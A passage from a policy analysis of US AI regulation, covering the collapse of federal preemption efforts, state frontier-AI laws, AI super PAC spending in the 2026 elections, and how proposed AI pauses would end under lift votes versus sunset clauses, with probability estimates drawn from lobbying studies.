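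That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favored the moratorium had no reason to vote for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A few days earlier, three Republicans, including Blackburn, had reportedly signed a letter against the moratorium, and two more had expressed concerns. Based on those numbers, the industry was heading for a narrow defeat, and one or two different votes might have changed the result.

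Halving the moratorium's term to five years did not win votes the way a sunset did for the assault weapons ban. The gun ban's doubters feared it would be permanent, so an end date answered their objection. But Blackburn objected that Tennessee might be unable to enforce its law during the moratorium's first few years. Five years is also a long time in AI. Amodei warned that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

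Supporters of an AI pause could run into the same problem. A company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry will fight a two-year pause about as hard as a ten-year one. A short pause may still win over legislators who worry about making a permanent mistake.

Attaching the moratorium to a must-pass bill also hurt the industry. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in May, said she would oppose it if it came back to the House with the moratorium still in it. With a one-vote margin, her threat put Trump's whole tax and spending program at risk, and Republican leaders wanted that program much more than the moratorium. In 2004 the gun lobby similarly gave up a bill it liked because of a clause it hated.

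### Later attempts in Congress and by executive order

In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. House leaders dropped the idea in early December because they lacked the votes. Later that month Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money.

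An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has made that argument against every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main court test has been over a 2024 Colorado law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. The law requires risk assessments for AI used in areas such as hiring, health care and housing.

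The most serious attempt at legislation came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had been a leading House supporter of the 2025 moratorium, although he had said a few months before that vote that "We can't preempt something with nothing." In exchange for preempting state laws, their 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden only state laws on AI development, and only for three years.

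| Proposal | Length | What states or the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Nothing |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | Broadband grants, exemptions for some laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Federal audits of leading developers |

Each new proposal would block state laws for less time and offered more in exchange, as Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts when the deciding legislators find the fallback acceptable. Tech Times reported that House Democrats still rejected the June draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer groups objected to it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

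Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could also produce a federal standard. If that standard overrode state laws for a fixed term, the companies would have to persuade Congress to renew the override.

### Four state bills

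Stopping California's SB 1047 was the industry's clearest success in defending the status quo. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, and the state could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Microsoft did not formally oppose it but preferred a national law, while Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it.

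Companies had won concessions before the final vote. After Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue companies that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the weaker bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after pressure from the industry and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi.

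A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower replacement, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It omits the outside audits and the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of its own. SB 53 partly grants this by letting companies meet the duty to report incidents through an equivalent federal rule if state officials approve it.

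New York's RAISE Act changed most between passage and signature. In June 2025 both chambers passed it with large majorities from both parties. That version barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, and she negotiated a version much closer to California's law before signing it in December. The signed version dropped the bar on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. It still requires companies to report a critical incident within 72 hours, a tighter deadline than California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

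In July 2026, by contrast, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

| Bill | Outcome | Outside audits | Result for companies that wanted no state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Full win |
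| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No | Partial win |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | No | Partial win |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Mostly a loss |

By a simple count, the industry won once and lost three times. Its record would look better under the 98-issue study's scoring, which counts partial successes. But it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because Newsom had his own doubts about SB 1047, and a state might have chosen a modest first law even without lobbying.

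The campaign in Congress may have hurt the industry in the states. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that trying to pass it in a Trump bill made it awkward for national Democrats to criticize any state AI law. Pelosi had earlier helped stop SB 1047. Supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's two Democratic senators would press Hochul to veto it, but in June 2025 neither had taken a position. The consultant was not neutral, but the explanation is plausible.

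### Lobbying budgets and super PACs

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosure reports. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, including many besides AI in Meta's case, so they don't show how much was spent on AI. The same problem weakened the spending figures in the 98-issue study.

Election spending is easier to trace. Much of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates if they don't coordinate with campaigns. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,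 and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, raised money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors to defeat candidates they saw as too close to the industry.

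Groups that favored regulation spent more on candidates than groups that opposed it, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures from federal filings up to November 6. A different tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts total AI spending at $79 million. Both totals are well below what Leading the Future said it had raised, partly because Gage's figures count only reported spending for or against candidates, and the network still had more than $20 million at the end.

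The 98-issue study found that big campaigns usually provoke big opposing campaigns, and here an AI company paid for much of the opposition. The elections therefore can't show whether a well-funded side beats a poorly funded one.

### Results in the 2026 elections

The two networks opposed each other in a June primary for a safely Democratic House seat in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Three groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came a close second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If the purpose was to frighten legislators away from AI bills, it is unclear whether the result did so.

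Of the first 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future to face a primary, 25 won, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. But a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing people who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Bos's model predicts that interest groups' success rates on the bills they sponsor are misleading in a similar way.

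Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general election races in November, and all three lost. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham. Estimates of what the network spent on Graham range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. It also spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary in North Carolina.

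Public First's results suggest that these losses had more to do with party than with AI. It backed candidates from both parties, and most of the Republicans also lost.

| General election candidates named by Gage | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats backed by Public First | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Public First | 1 | 4 |
| Democrats backed by Leading the Future | 1 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Leading the Future | 0 | 3 |

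The Democrats in the table won five out of five races and the Republicans one out of eight. The table leaves out most of Leading the Future's safe seats, so it isn't a full record of either network. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a few million dollars could hardly have saved Republican candidates from that swing. All 11 candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but this proves little because most of them were Republicans.

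Voters decided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will keep spending and is looking ahead to 2028.

### How the record fits the lobbying studies

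The fights in Congress fit the main finding of the 98-issue study, that defenders of existing policy usually win. If ending a pause required a vote to lift it, AI companies would again have to change existing policy, as they have failed to do in trying to override state laws since 2025. A sunset would suit them better because they would only have to block renewal, and they have had more success at stopping bills. SB 1047, for example, passed both chambers of California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

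The president's role fits the findings of the 98-issue study less well. Support from the administration was the best predictor of success in that study, yet the moratorium failed with it. One failure isn't surprising, because administrations in the study often didn't get the change they wanted. The second failure, on the defense bill, is harder to explain, because Trump had called for preemption himself. A likely reason is that he never punished Congress for refusing. He signed the 2025 tax bill without the moratorium, whereas George W. Bush had threatened to veto a funding bill over offshore drilling. A president who cared as much about ending an AI pause as Bush did about drilling would be far more dangerous to it.

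The state laws look more like the bargaining models than the 98 issues, where policy tended to change a lot or not at all. Companies that couldn't stop SB 53 or the RAISE Act still got rules they could accept. This suggests that companies would fight over which models a pause covers, how large the fines are and who checks compliance. Those details draw less attention from voters than a bill to end the pause outright, and a company needs only a few sympathetic legislators or a cautious president to change them.

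Supporters of a pause also can't assume that the coalition of 2025 would defend it. Many of the governors and attorneys general were protecting their own states' power, and a federal pause would not help them do that. Some might see it as another intrusion from Washington. Parts of the industry might be easier to win over, since several AI company leaders have called for slower development, but supporting a slowdown doesn't mean they would accept a legal halt that only Congress can lift.

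## How current proposals for an AI pause would end

A sunset clause would suit AI companies best, but neither of the two main pause bills in Congress has one. Both would keep the pause in force if nobody acted. Proposals from outside Congress vary more.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The newer one is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Democrats take over in January, but President Trump could veto either bill. In September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

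### A moratorium that only Congress can end

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a halt to building or upgrading AI data centers, the large computing sites where companies train and run models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would keep the moratorium in place until Congress has passed one or more laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws expressly ends it.

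The proposed moratorium on AI data centers would end only after laws required federal officials to approve AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared AI companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to stop new data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and let nearby communities reject them. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes these conditions more loosely as "comprehensive AI legislation" but also requires a law that expressly ends the moratorium.

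This is a lift vote with a list of instructions for a later Congress. That Congress could ignore the list and repeal the act with a one-sentence bill, so the Senate's 60-vote threshold would protect the moratorium more than the list would. The list might still affect bargaining, because companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to accept federal regulation they would otherwise fight, much as voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model accept a larger budget when the fallback is worse.

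Opponents would also have local arguments. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost local governments billions in tax revenue (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

The bill also bans exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. The clause for ending the moratorium covers only construction. Congress could therefore let companies build again but leave the export ban in place, and chip makers would then need another law to lift it.

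Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. As their methods improved, they could build more capable models with the same computers, so the moratorium might slow frontier development without stopping it.

### A pause that ends when a regulator is ready

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had probably already passed that level.

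According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the pause would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Stan reports that the regulator, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, must also be fully staffed. Congress would not have to vote again, so the agency would end the pause. MeriTalk first wrote that the pause would last until Congress set safety rules, then that a new agency would set them, which matches the sponsors' summary.

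Unlike the pause, the bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, so only a new law could end it. The ban covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The ban could therefore cover some models that companies already sell, and it would still apply after the pause ended.

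The department would enforce the ban too, so officials friendly to the industry could weaken it by reading the definition of superintelligence narrowly.

### Business influence on agency rules

Federal agencies usually make rules by publishing a draft, taking public comments, and then issuing a final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

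That is only about 50 comments per rule, so most of the rules probably got little public attention. Rules that would restart frontier AI development would get far more. But the study compared drafts with final rules, so it would miss any influence companies had before the agency published a draft.

Newer studies also find signs of business influence. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that agencies sent to the White House budget office for review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Companies may choose to lobby on rules the White House already wants to change, so this doesn't prove that lobbying caused the difference.

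Support from nonprofits can also be misleading. *Hall of Mirrors* (Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, 2021) studied federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When these nonprofits commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's position. AI companies already fund advocacy groups, so a new department would have trouble telling which of its supporters and critics were independent.

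This evidence of business influence is stronger than most of what researchers have found in Congress, so a pause's supporters face more risk if an agency can end the pause than if Congress must vote to lift it.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also reverse the usual effect of delay. A company that dislikes regulation normally gains when an agency is slow, because it can carry on as before until the rule takes effect. Under this bill, companies could not resume advanced work until the rules existed, so they would want the department to write lenient rules quickly, while supporters of the pause would gain from delay.

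### If the department never opens

If nobody set up the department, the pause would continue. Congress would have to fund it, the president would have to nominate its leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. This condition could go unmet for years, like the one in California's nuclear ban.

The Trump administration doesn't favor new AI regulators. According to Forkast, two of its senior officials co-hosted the G20 Carolina Principles, which advise against creating such regulators and which all 20 members endorsed in September 2026. Even for a president who shared that view, the quickest way to end the pause without Congress would be to build the regulator.

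Senators can also hold up a new agency. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm anyone to lead the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress changed how the bureau worked. The bureau could not use some of its powers without a director. President Obama appointed a director in January 2012 while the Senate was away, but the Senate did not confirm the appointee until July 2013.

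In the earlier example, the 52 senators who support a pause could use the same tactic and reject every nominee for secretary. A president who wanted to end the pause might then name an acting secretary, and a court might have to decide whether the department counted as fully staffed.

A president could also open the department quickly and have it adopt a few weak rules. Supporters of the pause might persuade a court to strike those rules down, but by then companies could have been training models for months. The law should therefore say whether the pause returns if a court rejects the rules that ended it.

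### Pauses with a fixed length

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the major labs did not pause. The letter did not say who could extend the pause beyond six months, so anyone who wanted a longer one would have had to persuade the labs again once that time had passed. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to stop, but did not suggest how long it should last.

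Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now wants AI to advance more slowly. In November 2026 he proposed that a company that develops a much more capable model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

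Each wait would end automatically, so anyone who wanted more time would have to persuade the agency before the deadline. The law requiring the waits could still be permanent, in which case companies would need a new law to repeal it. A company that used each new model to build the next could complete at most about six such steps a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the proposed wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. They assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might avoid some waits by improving their models in smaller steps.

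### A condition and a draft treaty

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that companies can build it safely. The statement doesn't say who would decide when either condition had been met, or how. A law could leave the decision to Congress, which would make it a lift vote, or to a regulator, which would make it an agency release. In both cases, disagreement among scientists would help the ban's supporters, because the ban would continue while the disagreement lasted.

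Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would bar training AI with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar limit. The treaty has no end date, but a country could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During those months, it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving.

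The United States has left a treaty with similar terms before. Its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses had no end date and allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 without a vote in Congress, and the treaty ended the following June. A president who opposed an AI treaty could probably do the same, although any American law that put the treaty into effect would remain until Congress repealed it. Inspectors would also struggle to stop a country as powerful as the United States or China from resuming work.

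| Proposal | What would end it | Who gains if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | A new law | Supporters |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | A working department with rules | Supporters |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | A new law | Supporters |
| 2023 open letter | At least six months passing | Companies |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days passing, unless an agency extends it | Companies |
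| 2025 superintelligence statement | A decision that both conditions are met | Supporters |
| Draft treaty | Withdrawal or a new agreement | Supporters |

### A divided industry

Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Some employees go further: an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer were among those who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Fortune.

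Some people who support slowing AI development oppose pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If Congress accepted that condition and let a pause end when another country refused to join, Chinese companies could affect American law by continuing to train models.

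Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace and points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere and still propose rules that suit his company. A leading developer can probably afford more safety testing than a small rival, so it might prefer a pause that ends for each company when that company's models pass a set of tests.

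The split among companies would matter more if ending the pause required a vote than if the pause expired automatically under a sunset clause, which wouldn't require them to agree on anything. To lift the pause by a vote, they would have to agree on a bill, or at least avoid fighting one another over it. Those that wanted permanent safety rules might oppose a simple repeal, while others might reject any bill that contained such rules.

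### The fear of a permanent pause

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests have lasted for decades. Barnett thought an indefinite AI pause was somewhat plausible and would be much worse than a short one, because it would postpone the benefits of AI and enforcing it around the world might require a dangerously powerful government.

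His examples show that a long ban is possible, but not how likely one is for AI. Few companies stood to make money from human cloning or nuclear tests, whereas AI companies would have a strong financial reason to fight a pause. States have also repealed several old bans on nuclear power when they wanted the electricity.

Barnett's concern is still reasonable. If 41 senators were enough to keep a pause in place, it could last for years after most of the Senate wanted to end it. People could die in those years because a treatment came too late. Amodei, who hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Congress can lift a pause that has gone on too long, but that would not help the people who had already died.

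### The fear of an early lapse

Other critics worry that a short pause would end before researchers knew how to build powerful AI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and suggested solving the safety problem could take decades. Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible and believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

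Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and used it for safety work, they could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause that expires after two years might be long enough. A deadline could also make researchers and officials use the time better, and a pause with a deadline would be easier to get through Congress than an open-ended one.

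But Congress would have to choose a sunset date before anyone knew whether Amodei or Lifland was right about how long safety research will take. If the research took longer than expected, the pause's supporters would need to win a renewal. This uncertainty therefore favors a lift vote over a sunset. It also favors regular reviews, because the research could finish early.

Congress could address both fears by scheduling a vote on lifting the pause every two years and keeping the pause in force if the vote failed. That would stop legislators from leaving an outdated pause in place by never discussing it. It would also give AI companies a guaranteed opportunity to end the pause, and their chances would depend heavily on the number of votes required. The 52 supporters in the earlier example could keep the pause in force if lifting it took 60 votes, but under a simple majority they would lose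 if two of them changed sides and the vice president broke the tie against them.

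## One AI pause calculated under different ending rules

Suppose Congress passes a pause on frontier AI and the two sides then fight over it for eight years. The 98-issue study estimated how often richer and poorer sides succeed when they defend or challenge existing policy. Those estimates give a rough idea of how long the pause would last under a lift vote and under a sunset. They come from mostly obscure disputes around 2000, so the results are only an illustration, better for comparing ending rules than for predicting how long a real pause would last.

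In this example, AI companies and their allies are at the 80th percentile of relative resources, so they have a bigger resource advantage over their opponents than about four fifths of the sides in the study had. Safety advocates are at the 20th percentile. The president takes no position at first.

### Surviving one Congress

Under a lift vote, the companies are challengers. Challengers with the companies' resources had a 32 percent chance of winning some change within a two-year Congress, which leaves the pause a 68 percent chance of surviving intact. The advocates are defenders, and defenders with the advocates' resources had a 76 percent chance of keeping existing policy. The two estimates, whose midpoint is 72 percent, differ because the study modeled challengers and defenders separately.

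Now suppose the pause has a sunset that falls during the same Congress. If the legal default counts as existing policy, the advocates become the challengers and have a 17 percent chance of success. The companies become the defenders and have a 94 percent chance of keeping that default, which leaves a 6 percent chance of renewal. The midpoint of the two renewal estimates is about 12 percent.

| Ending rule | Based on the challenger's chances | Based on the defender's chances | Midpoint |
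|---|---|---|---|
| Lift vote | 68% | 76% | 72% |
| Sunset, read literally | 17% | 6% | 12% |

Changing the ending rule changes the pause's chance of continuing by 51 to 70 percentage points. Moving a side from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources changes its chance of winning by only 15 points if it is challenging the status quo and 18 if it is defending it. Even if the pause's advocates were the richer side, they would renew an expiring pause only 24 to 32 percent of the time.

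The study's estimate of the resource effect is imprecise. For defenders, the coefficient is 1.24 with a standard error of 0.50, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 2.2. Even at the top of that range, resources would change a defender's chances by about 33 percentage points, around half the effect of the rule.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the ending rule itself, because supporters of a pause with a sunset would still have the advantages of the policy already being in force.

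### Whether renewal is really that hard

A 12 percent chance of renewal looks far too low for sunset clauses in general. Congress has renewed most expiring tax breaks, and the Swiss parliament has extended its moratorium on genetically modified crops five times. The literal reading assumes that legislators compare a renewal bill with what the law will be if the bill fails, but they may compare it with the policy already in force.

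Senate Republicans made the second comparison openly in 2025, when they were extending the expiring 2017 tax cuts. Congress measures a bill's cost against a baseline, a projection of future spending and revenue. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains that the usual baseline assumes temporary provisions will end on schedule. By that measure, extending the tax cuts would add $4 trillion to deficits over ten years. An alternative baseline assumes that Congress will extend them, so the extension appears to cost nothing. On June 30, Senate Republicans voted to use the alternative, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Vote to Mask $3.8 Trillion of Trump Tax Bill Costs* (2025).

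According to *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making* (Driessen, 2025), the justification seemed to be that taxpayers expected the cuts to continue. Senator Elizabeth Warren compared this to a tenant who thinks a second year's lease should be free because it is only an extension. Both baselines are defensible descriptions of the status quo, and Republicans had an obvious reason to prefer the one that left room for more tax cuts. Legislators who want an AI pause to continue would likewise call renewal a routine extension, while opponents would say Congress had promised to end the pause.

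If every legislator treated the policy in force as the status quo, the pause's supporters would again be defending it, and renewal would have the same 68 to 76 percent chance as the pause would have of surviving a vote to lift it. The 98-issue study's definition of the status quo supports this view. But renewal would still require a bill, and recent experience with surveillance shows how this process can go wrong.

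Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. In April 2026, a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded both failed in Congress (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Congress instead passed a stopgap to April 30. By June, further attempts at a temporary extension had failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The authority then lapsed. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying it to a voting bill he couldn't pass.

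So a long-standing policy with strong support inside the government lapsed, at least for a time. The surveillance did not have to stop that day, because a court authorizes it each year and the law lets collection continue until the current authorization runs out, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. A pause could have a similar grace period, such as a rule that companies must wait six months after expiry before starting a large training run. Supporters would then have time to pass a late renewal before anyone trained a new model.

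Evidence from Israel also suggests that renewal is far from automatic. Temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws studied had expired. Some were probably meant to end, so the share that expired isn't a failure rate for renewal campaigns.

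A 12 to 50 percent chance of renewal seems reasonable for an AI pause that needs its own renewal bill. The tax breaks were renewed more often, but they faced no opponent with the AI industry's resources.

### Expected years in force

Over eight years, the pause would face several Congresses. Let *s* be the chance that the pause survives a Congress in which opponents must pass a bill to end it, and let *r* be the chance that Congress renews it when a sunset arrives. Suppose the sunset comes after four years and each renewal lasts another four. For simplicity, assume that any repeal takes effect at the end of a Congress, so the pause is certain to last its first two years.

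| Years after enactment | Chance the pause is in force under a lift vote | Chance it is in force under a four-year sunset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–4 | *s* | *s* |
| 5–6 | *s*² | *rs* |
| 7–8 | *s*³ | *rs*² |

Each row covers two years, so the expected time in force is 2(1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³) under a lift vote and 2(1 + *s* + *rs* + *rs*²) under the sunset. With *s* at 0.72, the lift vote gives 5.2 years. The sunset gives 3.7 years if *r* is 0.12 and 4.7 years if *r* is 0.5.

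A sunset can still be worth accepting if it makes the pause easier to pass. To break even, it has to raise the chance of enactment enough to make up for the pause's shorter expected life. Dividing 5.2 by 3.7 gives about 1.4, so with a 12 percent chance of renewal, the sunset has to raise the chance of enactment by about 40 percent, for example from 10 percent to 14 percent.

| Chance of renewal | Expected years with the sunset | Increase in the chance of enactment needed to break even |
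|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3.7 | 40% |
| 30% | 4.2 | 25% |
| 50% | 4.7 | 12% |
| 72% | 5.2 | None |

If the pause is as likely to be renewed as to survive a vote to lift it, the two rules give the same result. The 40 percent figure uses the midpoints of the earlier ranges, and it could be anywhere from 31 to 51 percent if calculated from their ends.

Renewal can also come late. More than 50 tax breaks lapsed in January 2014, and Congress revived them only in December, according to the Durango Herald. If the pause had a 50 percent chance of renewal but the renewal came 11 months late, the expected time in force would fall by about a third of a year and the break-even increase would rise from 12 to 20 percent. These figures leave out the effect of any models companies trained during the gap.

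### Whether a sunset wins enough votes

In Fagan and Bilgel's sample of 1,025 bills, 13 percent of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent ones. If the time limit caused a quarter of that gap, it would raise the chance of enactment from 5 to 7 percent, just enough to break even in the worst case above. Their lower estimate of the causal effect, about 20 percentage points, would be enough if the open-ended pause had less than a 50 percent chance of passing.

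*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives a reason to expect less. Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law with no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation of the law. The laws concerned drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and were written with a liberal slant, a conservative slant, or neither.

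Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. The main pause bills in Congress come from the left, so a sunset might win few Republican votes. But the participants were members of the public reading short descriptions in 2019. Senators would know how hard renewal could be, and opponents of a pause might accept a sunset for that reason.

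Whether supporters should accept a sunset also depends on the open-ended pause's chance of passing. If that chance were already above about 72 percent, no sunset could make up for the lost years at the 12 percent renewal rate, because the 40 percent increase needed would take the chance above 100 percent. If the chance were close to zero, nearly any sunset would be worth accepting.

### What the president does to the odds

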